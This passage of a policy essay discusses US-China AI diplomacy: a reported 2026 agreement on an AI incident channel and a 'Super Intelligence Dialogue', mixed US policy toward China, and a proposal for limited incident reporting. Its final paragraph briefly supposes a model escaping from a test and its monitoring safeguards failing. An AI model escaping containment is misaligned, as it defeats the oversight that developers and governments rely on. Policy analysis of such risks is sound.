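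Each country could honour that promise without showing the other a model or a data centre. The same is largely true of the agreement that followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November. The reported terms do not commit either country to a joint laboratory.

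American policy on AI competition with China is still mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Yet the government has allowed NVIDIA to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues recommend first bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, which would cost far less than a laboratory and expose far less information.

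Even a channel for reporting AI incidents needs rules about what each side discloses. If a model escapes from a test, a full report could reveal what the model can do, how its developer monitors it and which safeguard failed. A short warning could instead give the time of the incident, the kind of system involved and whether the danger might cross a border. The two governments could agree on those items in advance, then decide case by case whether their experts need to know more.
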